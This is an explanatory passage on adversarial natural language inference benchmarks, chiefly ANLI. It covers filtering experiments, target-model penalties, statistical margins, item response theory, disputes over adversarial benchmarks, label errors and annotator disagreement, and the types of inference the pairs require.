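Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect of selection by varying the model used to select examples. They used adversarial filtering of existing datasets because writing a new ANLI for every model would have cost too much.

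Their filter, an adapted version of an algorithm called AFLite, works in steps. A pretrained model first trains on a tenth of MNLI's training data, and the algorithm then uses that model to turn each pair into a list of numbers. Many simple classifiers each learn to predict labels from the numbers for a random part of the training data. Every evaluation pair gets a predictability score:

predictability = (classifiers that predict its label correctly) / (all classifiers that try)

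The algorithm deletes pairs whose score reaches a set threshold, trains new classifiers on the remaining training data, and repeats until it finds few more pairs to delete. Phang and colleagues never trained the classifiers on the evaluation pairs, so the filter couldn't memorise them.

They did this with 18 models. The weakest, a small RoBERTa pretrained on a million words, scored 60.2% on unfiltered MNLI, and the strongest, a version of the newer DeBERTa network, scored 90.8%. They filtered SNLI and two sets of commonsense questions the same way, then tested all 18 models on every filtered set, averaging over three training runs and three filtering runs.

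Stronger filters generally produced sets that were harder for other models too. On the MNLI pairs that survived the strongest filter, no model scored above 45%, although most had scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. So pairs that are difficult for one good model tend to be difficult for others, including models with a different design. The weakest models were a small exception and did slightly better as the filters became stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak filters had kept pairs on which easy shortcuts fail, and that strong filters removed some of those pairs because strong models get them right.

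The rankings of the models were less stable, and on the filtered versions of MNLI and SNLI they varied greatly with the choice of filter. They varied less on the commonsense questions, where stronger models still tended to score higher. One possible explanation is that filtered sets are unreliable for comparing models. Phang and colleagues suggest another, that when every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few lucky answers can move one up several places. Both explanations could be true, and either is a reason not to choose a model by such a ranking.

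A model also did especially badly on a set filtered with its own pretrained network. On such sets, nearly all models fell several places in the ranking and none rose. The only exceptions to the drop were the weakest models, which were already at the bottom. The tested models were trained separately from the copies used for filtering, so the disadvantage came from the shared pretraining and design.

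Finally, Phang and colleagues looked at the five labels annotators had given each MNLI and SNLI evaluation pair. The stronger the filter, the less annotators agreed on the remaining pairs. Agreement was high on the pairs removed in the first pass, whichever model did the filtering. Low agreement can mean that a pair is difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these.

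This probably applies only partly to ANLI. A filter can only keep pairs already in the dataset, so if few MNLI pairs are both clear and hard, a strong filter will leave mostly unclear ones. ANLI's writers made new pairs, and verifiers checked the ones in the test sets, so there is less reason to expect the same drift towards disputed labels, although how well the checks worked is a separate question. The extra harm to the model used for selection should still carry over, because selection itself causes it.

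### How the untargeted models did on ANLI

Phang and colleagues checked this in a smaller experiment by training their models only on SNLI and MNLI and testing them on ANLI's development sets. On R1, about half the models scored at chance, and the stronger ones scored significantly above it. On R2 and R3, most models scored at chance, and only the largest DeBERTa models did better. RoBERTa-Large, the target model, scored markedly below chance on both.

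By the baseline from the toy case, a good model whose errors were unrelated to RoBERTa's should have scored about as well on R2 and R3 as on any pairs written about those passages. Most of the models scored about 33%, which is strong evidence against ANLI being hard only for its targets. But ANLI is also harder for its targets than for other models. Phang and colleagues are careful about this difference because only two of their models had served as targets.

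The extra penalty for being the target appears to be about eight to ten points for RoBERTa, based on the leaderboard that Nie and colleagues keep with the data. ALBERT, another pretrained network from 2019, was never a target. On R1, which targeted BERT, ALBERT scores 73.6% and RoBERTa scores 73.8%. On R2 and R3, which targeted RoBERTa models, ALBERT scores 58.6% and 53.4%, putting it 9.7 and 9.0 points ahead of RoBERTa. XLNet shifts in the same direction, from 6.2 points behind RoBERTa on R1 to 1.8 and 3.9 points ahead on R2 and R3.

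Another set of results suggests a smaller penalty. Vania, Htut and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory*, trained RoBERTa and ALBERT on SNLI, MNLI and ANLI. ALBERT led by about nine points on R1 and about thirteen on R2 and R3, so its lead grew by only about four points. They had tuned the training settings for RoBERTa and reused them for ALBERT, which if anything should have favoured RoBERTa. ALBERT was also the best of their models across 29 datasets, so part of its lead on ANLI probably reflects ability.

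A penalty of four to ten points can reverse the ranking of two models, but it explains only a small part of the gap between RoBERTa's 91% on MNLI and its 44.4% on R3. RoBERTa reached 49.8% on R3 when trained with InfoBERT and 48.4% with ALUM, both still below ALBERT's score. Phang and colleagues advise against measuring an adversarial dataset's difficulty with the model it was written against. By that standard, ALBERT's scores of 58.6% on R2 and 53.4% on R3 are fairer measures of how hard those rounds were in 2019 than RoBERTa's.

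### Long passages and unfamiliar genres

The untargeted models may have struggled for reasons unrelated to the adversarial writing. ANLI's premises are much longer than MNLI's, and many come from Wikipedia, which MNLI doesn't use. Wikipedia also contains many dates and figures. In the development sets that Nie and colleagues compared, 72% of R1 premises contained a number, versus about 16% of MNLI premises.

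A clean test would give writers the same passages without a model to beat. Nobody did this for ANLI, but its collection statistics allow a similar comparison. In R2, the target models gave the writer's intended label on 83.4% of all the hypotheses written, even though the writers were trying to fool them. On the R2 test set, the target scored 19.3%. The passages came from the same source and the models had the same design and training, so the difference comes from keeping only the errors, not from length or genre.

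The 83.4% figure is approximate, because nobody checked the labels on the pairs that the models got right. It is also lower than RoBERTa's 91% on MNLI. Longer premises, the writers' efforts to fool the models, and the writers' mistakes may each explain some of that gap. Longer premises could also help the writers by giving them more facts to combine in a hypothesis.

Length alone seems to lower accuracy very little. One of the stress tests by Naik and colleagues pads the premise with irrelevant words, and RoBERTa scored about 88% on it after training on SNLI, MNLI and FEVER and then tuning on some of the test's own data. But padding is easier to ignore than a paragraph of relevant facts, so this result is weak evidence of how models handle passages like ANLI's.

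The effect of genre is easier to see in R3, where writers tested the same target models on several genres under the same rules. Writers found verified errors in 6.9% of the examples based on Wikipedia. The published totals imply a rate of about 9.0% for the other genres. The increase is noticeable, but the models were still right far more often than wrong. Within MNLI, a change of genre makes even less difference. RoBERTa trained on everything scored 91.0% on the genres in its MNLI training data and 90.6% on the others.

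### How precise are the scores?

A test set is a sample, so a model's score would vary somewhat if the sample were different. For accuracy p on n independent items, the usual 95% margin is:

margin = 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

| Test set | Pairs | Accuracy | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANLI R1 or R2 | 1,000 | 50% | ±3.1 |
| ANLI R3 | 1,200 | 50% | ±2.8 |
| All three rounds | 3,200 | 50% | ±1.7 |
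| MNLI matched development set | 9,815 | 90% | ±0.6 |

MNLI has a smaller margin of error mainly because it has more pairs, and partly because p(1 − p), where p is accuracy, shrinks as p moves away from 50%. Pairs that share a premise aren't fully independent, so the true margins are probably a little wider.

The margin of error for a difference between two models is about 1.4 times the margin for one model if their errors are unrelated, and smaller if they tend to fail on the same pairs. On R3, it is up to about four points. ALBERT's nine-point lead over RoBERTa is therefore too large to be sampling error, XLNet's 3.9-point lead is borderline, and the 0.9-point gap between RoBERTa and BERT is too small to distinguish them.

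MNLI separates BERT from RoBERTa more clearly than ANLI does. When both models had trained on all the data, they were 5 points apart on the matched MNLI pairs, over five times the margin of error for a difference. Across all of ANLI they were 4.4 points apart, less than twice the margin. But MNLI doesn't separate the best models well. The four best in Phang and colleagues' experiment scored between 90.2% and 90.8% on it, too close to rank them, while their scores on one of the commonsense question sets ranged from 83.2% to 87.6%.

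### Both datasets on one scale

Accuracy doesn't show whether a low score comes from many moderately hard items or from a few impossible ones. Vania and colleagues examined individual items with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It assumes that each model has one ability level, θ, and that the chance of a correct answer to a given item is:

p(θ) = γ + (1 − γ) / (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

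Here β is the item's difficulty, γ is the chance that a very weak model guesses right, and α is discrimination, or how sharply success rises with ability around the item's difficulty. Vania and colleagues estimated these values from the answers of 18 models (a different 18 from those in the filtering study), each tested at five stages of training, so every item had 90 answers.

They then measured how useful each item would be for detecting improvement beyond the best current model, using the slope of the item's curve at that model's ability. By this measure, an item can be too hard to be useful as well as too easy. If an item has α = 1 and γ = 1/3, and the best model has θ = 2, the slope is 0.167 when the item's difficulty is also 2. When the difficulty is −2, the model is right 99% of the time and the slope is only 0.012. The slope is also 0.012 when the difficulty is 6, because the model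 is still almost guessing and a slightly better one would be too.

MNLI and SNLI were among the easiest of the 29 datasets and left little room to measure progress. Most ANLI items were relatively hard but only moderately good at separating strong models from weak ones. Quoref (reading), HellaSwag (commonsense) and MC-TACO (knowledge about time) had the most items suited to telling the best models apart. Vania and colleagues conclude that datasets with many hard examples don't always contain examples that separate strong models from weak ones.

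This supports the view that ANLI is harder than MNLI for a range of models, but 14 of the 18 were RoBERTa models, and twelve of those were versions pretrained on limited amounts of text. RoBERTa was the target in R2 and R3, so some of what appears on the scale as general difficulty may be particular to RoBERTa. The scale also assumes that each model has a single ability level, so it can't represent a model that is good at one kind of inference and bad at another.

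An item can have a high difficulty value without needing deep inference. One of MNLI's hardest items has a premise about children who were "pushed out of adult conversation" and "just really pushed to the side". The label is entailment, which most people would find trivial to work out because the hypothesis repeats the premise in nearly the same words.

### The dispute over adversarial benchmarks

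Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, propose four criteria for a good benchmark:

- A higher score should be strong evidence that a system is better at the task. The examples therefore have to cover the full range of relevant language and offer no shortcut to a high score.
- The labels should be correct, and the benchmark should deal properly with examples that people reasonably read in different ways.
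- The test set should be large or hard enough to detect any difference that matters. Improving from 98% to 98.1% removes the same share of errors as improving from 80% to 81%, but takes about a hundred times as many examples to detect.
- The benchmark should discourage harmful social biases, for instance by adding separate tests for them.

They believe that no benchmark for a difficult, broad language task meets all four. Ordinary crowdsourced datasets fall short because they contain too many repetitive, easy cases. Still, Bowman and Dahl want to repair such datasets rather than replace them with adversarial ones, which they say ensure low scores but obscure "the abilities that we want our benchmarks to measure".

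One of Bowman and Dahl's reasons is coverage. If the target model already handles some kind of inference well, pairs of that kind drop out of the test, and a later model could lose the skill without any effect on its score. Another is the incentive for researchers. A new model can beat the target by making fewer errors or just different ones, as C does in the toy case. Bowman and Dahl imagine a developer who deliberately avoids the target's pretraining data so that the new model makes different mistakes, which could leave it "different without being better".

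Nie and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism, and note that their method would work just as well with more varied target models. Kiela and colleagues concede more. They agree that adversarial collection can produce unnatural data, and call the objection that nobody can collect data against future models "very valid". They reply that good models with varied designs should together be a reasonable stand-in for future ones, and that researchers should also test on good static datasets. They also defend the focus on errors, because they are more interested in the worst case than the average case, and a system in a critical role has to handle both.

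Kiela and colleagues argue that dependence on the target model isn't yet a big problem because ANLI scores don't differ dramatically between models. After training on all the data, BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa do score within five points of one another on R2 and R3. But the gaps are larger for target models on their own rounds, where RoBERTa was 13 points behind a weaker model. ALBERT also had a lead of nine points or more.

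The same scores give mixed support to the worry about "different without being better." RoBERTa beat BERT by 5 points on MNLI but practically tied with it on R2 and R3, so a real advantage didn't show up in those rounds of ANLI. In Vania and colleagues' experiment, ALBERT scored slightly below RoBERTa on MNLI but far above it on ANLI. Their other datasets suggest that ALBERT was the better model, which was visible on ANLI but not on MNLI.

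Bowman and Dahl seem clearly right about coverage. The R2 test set leaves out more than 80% of what people wrote about its passages, including the inferences RoBERTa could already make. Testing on MNLI as well, as Kiela and colleagues recommend, restores some of this coverage, but only for short premises and MNLI's genres. Their argument from the worst case is weaker for ANLI than for the live contest, because ANLI's pairs are hard cases for BERT and RoBERTa, and a later model may fail on quite different ones.

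Another defence is that a new round can always follow when an old one becomes too easy. In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) studied mathematically what happens when people alternate between collecting data and training models, as Nie and colleagues did. They proved that models improve at first but that progress can stall after only three rounds. A more complicated design, in which the rounds depend on one another in a hierarchy, guarantees more progress. The theorem doesn't show that ANLI had stalled when it stopped at three rounds, but it counts against Kiela and colleagues' hope that repeated rounds will eventually fix any bias in a model.

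The two sides agree most about live contests. Bowman and Dahl see a place for occasional competitions, alongside ordinary benchmarks, that compare how hard different systems are for people to fool. Kiela and colleagues treat the error rate during collection as a measure in its own right. That rate is calculated over everything people write, including what the model gets right, so it avoids the selection problem of the toy case. A fair contest would still have to give every system the same kind of passages, since the error rate in R3 varied with the genre.

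## Are the labels right?

When a target model's answer differed from an ANLI writer's label, the writer was sometimes wrong. Adversarial collection selects for these disagreements, so it gathers the writers' mistakes along with the model's.

### How writers' mistakes pile up

Suppose writers produce 1,000 hypotheses and mislabel 5% of them, while the model finds the truly correct label 90% of the time. The model gets 95 of the 950 correctly labelled pairs wrong. It gets 45 of the 50 mislabelled pairs right, but each of these looks like a model error because the answer differs from the writer's. That makes 140 apparent errors, of which 45, or about a third, are really the writers'. (This ignores the five pairs that both get wrong, which change little.)

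If verifiers reject 90% of the 45 bad pairs and none of the good ones, about 5% of the remaining labels are still wrong, so checking only brings the error rate back down to the writers' original rate. If the verifiers had checked a random sample of the 1,000 pairs equally well, only about 0.5% of the remaining labels would be wrong.

In general, if writers mislabel a share w of pairs, the model is right with probability a, and verifiers reject a share c of the mislabelled pairs, then:

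wrong labels after checking = (1 − c)wa / [ (1 − c)wa + (1 − w)(1 − a) ]

| Model accuracy | Real model errors per 1,000 | Writers' mistakes that look like model errors | Their share before checking | Wrong labels after checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95 | 45 | 32% | 5% |
| 95% | 48 | 48 | 50% | 9% |
| 98% | 19 | 49 | 72% | 21% |

The writers and verifiers are equally good in every row. The labels get worse only because the model gets better.

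In ANLI, apparent model errors made up 18.54% of all hypotheses, and verifiers confirmed about half of these errors (9.52% of all hypotheses). Either the writers made more mistakes than in the example, or the verifiers rejected some good pairs, or some pairs had no single right label. If the verifiers rejected 90% of the bad pairs and kept all the good ones, about one in ten labels in the development and test sets would still be wrong. The verifiers would have had to reject about 97% of the bad pairs to bring that down to 3%.

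By the same reasoning, a smaller share of the training set should be mislabelled. The writer and the model agreed on most of its pairs, and in the first example fewer than 1% of such pairs are mislabelled, even though nobody checked them. But this assumes that writers and models make unrelated mistakes, and a misleading passage could easily confuse both.

### What the agreement figures cover

A pair needed the support of two verifiers to enter ANLI's development or test set, with a third breaking ties. If each verifier independently accepts a mislabelled pair with probability q, the pair gets through with probability:

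q² + 2q(1 − q)q = q²(3 − 2q)

If each verifier misses 20% of bad labels, about 10% of mislabelled pairs get through. If each misses only 10%, about 3% get through, so a 97% rejection rate is possible. That rate is less plausible if a confusing pair tends to mislead all the verifiers in the same way.

Nie and colleagues report agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the matches that people would produce by chance:

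κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the average share of annotator pairs that agree on an item, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, about one third with three balanced labels. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. In R1, P is about 0.81, so kappa is (0.81 − 0.33) / 0.67, or 0.72.

| | R1 | R2 | R3 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.70 | – |
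| Verifiers' labels that match the writer's | 86.1% | 84.6% | 83.9% | 85.8% | 85.2% |
| Pairs on which one of the first two verifiers dissented | 28% | 31% | 32% | – | – |

The last row is calculated from the other two, which give the same result. It means nearly a third of the pairs in the development and test sets needed a tie-break.

ANLI's agreement figures aren't fairly comparable with those of the older datasets, though they appear to match. ANLI's figures cover the writer and the first two verifiers, and only on pairs that passed the check. At least one of those verifiers agreed with the writer on every such pair, so their agreement with the writer couldn't have been lower than 50%, even if they were careless. The SNLI and MNLI figures have no such filter. On a rejected pair, at most one of the first two verifiers can have agreed with the writer, so including the rejected pairs would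 bring ANLI's agreement to no higher than about 68%. That comparison would be unfair to ANLI, since these are pairs on which a model had already disagreed with the writer.

Kappa also falls only slightly between rounds. In R1, kappa was 0.70 on the development set and 0.74 on the test set, a difference as large as the one between R1 and R3.

Agreement doesn't guarantee that a label is correct either. In one R3 example, the premise is that Greg, who was filling in a survey, gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis is "He gave some of the information he felt comfortable sharing." The writer and both verifiers chose contradiction, because people who say "some" usually mean "not all". ANLI counts the model's answer, entailment, as an error, even though it is correct in formal logic, since anyone who gave all of the information also gave some of it.

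### An expert reads the development sets

Williams and colleagues had a linguist read all 3,200 pairs in ANLI's development sets, which took several hundred hours. The linguist's main task was to sort the inferences by type, but they also marked labels that seemed wrong and pairs that could reasonably have more than one label. The linguist disputed 3.3% of the labels in R1, 2.5% in R2 and 2.2% in R3, and found about 3% of pairs ambiguous. Nie and colleagues had earlier reviewed 500 pairs per round and flagged 3% to 4% as ambiguous or debatable.

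In one disputed pair, the premise explains how to limbo with a long pole or a broom, and the hypothesis is that limbo is a type of dance. The gold label is neutral. The premise doesn't call limbo a dance, but most people who know the word know it is one. Whether the label is wrong depends on how much background knowledge a reader may use, and the instruction to choose "definitely correct" doesn't specify this.

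The linguist found slightly fewer wrong labels in later rounds (2.2%, compared with 3.3% earlier), but the difference is within sampling error. From the arithmetic above, you would expect more wrong labels in later rounds because the target models were better.

These low rates are less reliable than they look. A second expert reviewed about 200 of the pairs, and the two experts agreed on which labels were errors about as often as they would have by chance. They agreed on 94.5% of pairs, but two people who each flagged 3% of pairs at random would agree on about 94%, because both would leave most pairs unflagged. Corrected for chance, their agreement was −0.02. These two figures can only both be true if the experts flagged none of the same labels. Between them they flagged 11, or about 5.5% of the sample. Their corrected agreement on which pairs were ambiguous was also low, at 0.19.

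The linguist was also explaining how a reader would reach the given label, which probably made the label easier to accept than if the linguist had judged the pair without seeing it. In the version of their paper published in 2022, Williams and colleagues put ambiguous and disputed pairs at about 3% to 5%.

### Labels that expire

Some labels were right when people wrote them but aren't now. An R2 premise describes *Toolbox Murders*, a 2004 horror remake of a 1978 film of the same name. The hypothesis is "Toolbox Murders is both 41 years old and 15 years old." The writer explained that it was 2019, so the original was 41 and the remake 15. Both verifiers agreed, and the gold label is entailment. In 2026 the films are 48 and 22 years old, so a model that uses the current date should call the hypothesis false, which counts as an error on ANLI.

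Even in 2019, the label depended on reading one title as the name of two films. The target model answered "contradiction", which is sensible if the title refers only to the film in the premise.

The linguist marked a similar pair as ambiguous. Its premise says that *Henry V* is a 2012 British television film, and its hypothesis is "Henry V is 7 years old this year". The right label depends on the current year, the month of the first broadcast and when the writer wrote the sentence, none of which is in the premise. Williams and colleagues count the current year among the common facts that an average person knows and a model may not. Relying on it is awkward for a fixed test set, whose labels stay the same as the year changes.

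### A hundred opinions on MNLI

MNLI has a similar problem with pairs that closely divided its annotators. For *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 1,599 MNLI pairs. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, also covers part of SNLI and a different task about explaining events, but not ANLI.

The researchers wanted to measure disagreement, so they couldn't use agreement to check the quality of the work. Instead, they tested workers on pairs that almost everyone labels the same way. About 40% failed the entry test. The researchers also hid such pairs in the real work, about one in every ten, and blocked another 14% for getting too many of them wrong.

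The MNLI pairs that Nie, Zhou and Bansal relabelled all came from the matched development set, and the original label on each had just three of five votes. The new majority label differed from the original on 31.77% of them, but because they chose only these narrowly decided pairs, this isn't MNLI's overall error rate. The changed labels make up about 5% of the whole matched development set. Nobody relabelled the pairs whose original label had four or five votes, so the full share could be higher, though probably not by much. In a pilot with 100 SNLI pairs on which all five original annotators had agreed, new annotators disagreed far less than on the narrowly decided pairs.

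Some of the original labels were plainly wrong. In one pair, a man sees "Adrin's hands cocking back a pair of dragon-hammered pistols", and the hypothesis is that he had spotted Adrin preparing to fire. The original annotators voted three to two for neutral, but 94 of the 100 new annotators chose entailment.

Other pairs divide people almost evenly. One premise describes men at a bar who see a blonde woman "with a fabulous face and figure to match". The hypothesis is that the men didn't appreciate her figure. Contradiction got 56 votes and neutral 44. Five people can't reliably identify the majority label on such a pair. If the population splits 60 to 40 between two labels, a three-to-two vote among five people will favor the less popular label 40% of the time.

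Even with 100 people labeling each pair, the majority label can change when a different 100 people do the labeling. Nie, Zhou and Bansal gave 200 of these MNLI pairs to another 100 people each, and the new majority matched the first ChaosNLI majority on 86% of them and MNLI's original label on 66%.

RoBERTa, trained on SNLI and MNLI, scored 67.4% on the original labels of the 1,599 pairs, about as well as the second panel of people. On the new labels it scored 63.5%, more than 20 points below the panel. All nine models in the study did worse on the new MNLI labels than on the old ones. They may have learned patterns in MNLI's labelling, including signs of which label the writer had in mind. But the same models did better on SNLI's new labels than on its old ones, so this can't be the whole explanation. In tests by Madaan and colleagues, Llama 3.1 405B, a general language model, scored 64.0%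 on the old MNLI labels and 69.7% on the new ones.

### Mistakes and real disagreements

A split vote doesn't show whether the minority made a mistake or had a reasonable view. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) tried to separate the two by asking annotators to reconsider their own labels. Four annotators with training in computational linguistics labelled 500 of ChaosNLI's MNLI pairs. They could choose more than one label and explained each choice in a sentence. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each made sense for its label.

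Weber-Genzel and colleagues count a label as an error if nobody who chose it still accepts their own explanation. In one pair, the premise is that a price for newspaper preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the hypothesis is "Newspaper preprints can cost as much as $5." Annotators chose all three labels in the first round. Those who had chosen entailment and contradiction later rejected their own reasoning, which left only neutral. But two of the other three annotators thought the argument for contradiction made sense, so a rule based on other annotators' judgments would have kept that label.

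In the first round, annotators gave the 500 pairs 878 labels, counting each different label once per pair. They later withdrew 129 of these, or about 15%. These were mistakes in the new annotations, not in MNLI's original labels. The remaining labels still averaged 1.5 per pair, so much of the disagreement was apparently real. If a pair has several defensible labels, accepting only one penalises reasonable answers.

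Finding the mistakes automatically was harder. Weber-Genzel and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge the explanations and ranked the labels by its scores. Of the 100 labels ranked most suspect, 46 were errors, compared with 47 when they used the other annotators' judgments and about 15 for a random ranking. GPT-4 did worse than the annotators over the full list, but much stronger language models have appeared since. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the same repeated judgments to estimate each pair's difficulty separately from lasting differences between annotators.

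### What ANLI training does to confidence

A filter that requires verifiers to agree may also remove pairs on which people reasonably differ, and a model trained on the remaining pairs might then learn that every pair has one obvious answer. Li and Michael (2022), in *Overconfidence in the Face of Ambiguity with Adversarial Data*, tested this with three versions of RoBERTa, one trained on SNLI and MNLI, one on ANLI, and one on all three. They ran each model on the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI and compared the probability it gave each label with the share of people who chose that label.

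Li and Michael measured uncertainty by perplexity, which can be read as the effective number of labels that share the probability. It is 1 when all the probability is on one label and 3 when it is divided equally among the three. In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a person gliding with a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person is falling to safety with it. The 100 annotators split evenly between entailment and neutral, which gives a perplexity of 2. A model that gave entailment 98% and the other labels 1% each would have a perplexity of only 1.1.

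They also measured how far the model's probabilities q were from the people's shares p:

divergence = Σ p(label) × log[ p(label) / q(label) ]

For the parachute pair, the overconfident model's divergence would be about 1.6. A model that gave entailment 60%, neutral 38% and contradiction 2% would have a divergence of about 0.05. Both would choose entailment, so their accuracy on this pair would be the same.

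The three versions had similar accuracy at every level of human disagreement, but the version trained only on ANLI was much more confident, and its confidence fell less when people disagreed. Its probabilities were also much further from the shares of people who chose each label, especially on ambiguous pairs. When it was more than 80% confident, it was right less often than its confidence implied, clearly on SNLI but only marginally on MNLI. The version trained on all three datasets wasn't overconfident in this way.

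Li and Michael suspect the agreement filter is the cause but offer other explanations. ANLI's writers may have preferred clear-cut pairs because they wanted errors that verifiers would confirm. ANLI's texts also differ from those in the test, and its training set is far smaller than the other two combined. A mismatch in texts would probably have lowered accuracy too, but accuracy didn't fall.

The agreement filter seems a weak explanation, because verifiers never saw most of the training pairs. Another kind of selection may matter more, since the unchecked pairs are those on which the writer and the model agreed, and agreement is more likely when the answer is obvious. Training a model only on ANLI's verified errors would help separate the two explanations. Li and Michael also suggest using the original, unfiltered data to study how much people disagree about ANLI's labels.

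The practical lesson for training a model is to include ordinary data as well, as Nie and colleagues did, though it isn't known how much is enough.

### How high can a score go?

A system that always gave the right answer would still lose a point for every wrong label. The available evidence gives these rough ceilings:

| Test data and evidence | Doubtful labels | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched development set, new majority in ChaosNLI | about 5% | about 95% |
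| ANLI development sets, labels disputed by one expert | 2–3% | 97–98% |
| ANLI, about 200 pairs, labels disputed by either expert | 5.5% | about 94% |
| ANLI, if verifiers rejected 90% of bad pairs | about 10% | about 90% |

None of these ceilings is a strict limit. A model can score above the ceiling if it learns to reproduce the wrong labels, as RoBERTa may have done on MNLI. The ANLI figures also leave out most of the pairs the linguist called ambiguous, and a careful reader could lose a few more points on those.

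MNLI has had little room for measurable improvement since 2019, when RoBERTa scored about 91%, close to Nangia and Bowman's estimate of 92% for human accuracy. RoBERTa's score on the ChaosNLI pairs implies that more than half of its MNLI errors fell on the sixth of the development set where the label was decided by a narrow vote. The original label for these pairs is often not the majority view. A model could therefore gain one or two points above 91% by predicting those votes better, without getting better at inference.

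Wrong labels explain little of the early models' failure on ANLI. RoBERTa got more than half of R3 wrong, and even the most pessimistic estimate in the table accounts for only about ten percentage points of that. Uncertainty about the labels matters more for a model that scores around 90%. If the linguist is right, such a model still makes real errors on several percent of the examples, but if the verifiers missed wrong labels on one example in ten, it may make almost none.

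## What kinds of inference do ANLI examples need?

Even a correct label doesn't show what inferences a reader must make to reach it. A model might get an ANLI pair wrong because the pair requires subtracting dates, knowing that lampposts don't move, or reading "some" as the writer meant it. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues had their linguist tag every pair in ANLI's development sets with the kinds of inference it needs.

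### The tags

The scheme has 40 tags, arranged under five main types that Nie and colleagues had already proposed. A pair can have several tags. The linguist used a tag only if they believed a person would need that kind of inference to reach the label, a rule that a word-counting program couldn't have applied. For example, "and" appears in 85% of R1 premises, but an inference about "and", "or" or "but" helps decide the label in only 5.5% of R1 pairs.

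The examples below come from the 2020 version of the paper by Williams and colleagues, with the premises shortened.

| Type | What it covers | Premise | Hypothesis | Gold label | Target model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Quantities, dates, ages, counting | Mark Leiter and Jonathan Spector founded the Demand Institute. | "The Demand Institute was founded by two men." | Entailment | Neutral |
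| Basic | Word meanings, comparisons, negation, "and" and "or", cause and effect, idioms | Dan accidentally burned a steak. | "The steak was cooked for too long or on too high a temperature." | Entailment | Neutral |
| Reference | What a phrase refers to, names, family relations | Tim, a tutor, could not get through to "him", his latest student, and gave up. | "Tim gave up on her eventually." | Contradiction | Entailment |
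| Tricky | Grammar and word order, implied meanings, wordplay | Two wrestlers will be on *Raw*. | "Raw is not an anagram of war" | Contradiction | Entailment |
| Reasoning | Facts, plausibility, and what is part of what, using knowledge from outside the text | Latin Jam Workout, a dance programme, began in Los Angeles. | "Latin Jam Workout was not created in a latin american country" | Entailment | Contradiction |

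The types overlap within a pair. The Demand Institute example needs counting, but also the knowledge that Mark and Jonathan are usually men's names.

The second expert's tags show how personal these judgments were. That expert's sample had grown to 300 pairs by the time Williams and colleagues published the paper in 2022. The last column of this table is calculated from how often each expert used the tag.

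| Type | Pairs tagged by the linguist | Pairs tagged by the second expert | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 94 | 112 | 88.6% | 55% |
| Basic | 122 | 128 | 69.2% | 51% |
| Reference | 88 | 136 | 64.5% | 52% |
| Tricky | 89 | 105 | 64.5% | 56% |
| Reasoning | 176 | 226 | 59.1% | 54% |

Williams and colleagues report average agreement of 72% on the top-level tags and 91% on the finer ones, and consider this acceptable. The 91% is inflated because most of the finer tags are rare, and the experts were counted as agreeing whenever neither used one. The numerical tag seems dependable, but agreement on the reasoning tag, which is the most common, was little better than chance. Much of the disagreement was about whether a pair needed an outside fact. The linguist thought 61 pairs did, and the second expert thought 174 did. On average, the linguist gave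 each pair 2.25 tags and the second expert gave it 3.02, but they had only 1.20 in common.

The reasoning results are therefore one linguist's careful opinion. If the linguist was consistent, changes between rounds are safer to interpret than the absolute level.

### Why numbers became rarer

| Share of pairs with the tag (%) | R1 | R2 | R3 | R3, Wikipedia only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 40.8 | 38.5 | 20.3 | about 40 |
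| Basic | 31.4 | 41.2 | 50.2 | about 42 |
| Reference | 24.5 | 29.4 | 27.5 | about 33 |
| Tricky | 29.5 | 29.1 | 25.6 | about 26 |
| Reasoning | 58.4 | 62.7 | 63.9 | about 73 |

Williams and colleagues give the shares for all 2,200 Wikipedia pairs together. R1 and R2 used only Wikipedia, so subtracting them leaves the 200 Wikipedia pairs in R3. With so few pairs, the figures in the last column have a margin of error of about six or seven points.

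The share of numerical pairs fell by almost half between R2 and R3. Retraining may have made the target models better with numbers, or R3's new genres may have contained fewer numbers.

The change of premises explains the drop in numerical examples much better than the change of target model does. R2 used a different target model from R1 but drew its premises from the same source, and the numerical share fell by only 2.3 points, which is within sampling error. In R3, only 3.5% of the fiction pairs and 10.5% of the how-to pairs were numerical, while the share for Wikipedia premises stayed at about 40%.

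The later models may still have been better with numbers, because each type's share of a model's errors stays the same if the model improves equally at everything. As a rough estimate, multiplying the numerical share by the rate of verified errors, writers fooled the model with a numerical pair in 7.5% of all hypotheses in R1, 3.1% in R2 and 2.8% on R3's Wikipedia premises. They therefore fooled the later models with numerical pairs less than half as often, but the same was true of most other types. RoBERTa also replaced BERT after R1, so the improvement can't all be due to retraining.

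The share of basic inferences rose by ten points between R1 and R2, which is more than sampling error would explain, and the source of the premises did not change. Writers relied more on word meanings and negation, probably because of the new target model. The share rose further in R3 because of the other genres, since it barely changed for Wikipedia premises.

Among examples with Wikipedia premises, the share tagged as reasoning rose from 63% in R2 to about 73% in R3. This suggests that writers relied more on outside knowledge as the models improved, but the reasoning tag is the least reliable of the five.

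### What older models found hardest

Williams and colleagues also tested the three target models and five others trained on all of ANLI, and recorded the average probability each gave to the gold label. A model that gave equal probability to all three labels would score 0.33. They concluded that pairs in the Tricky category were hardest for every model, followed by those in Reasoning and Reference.

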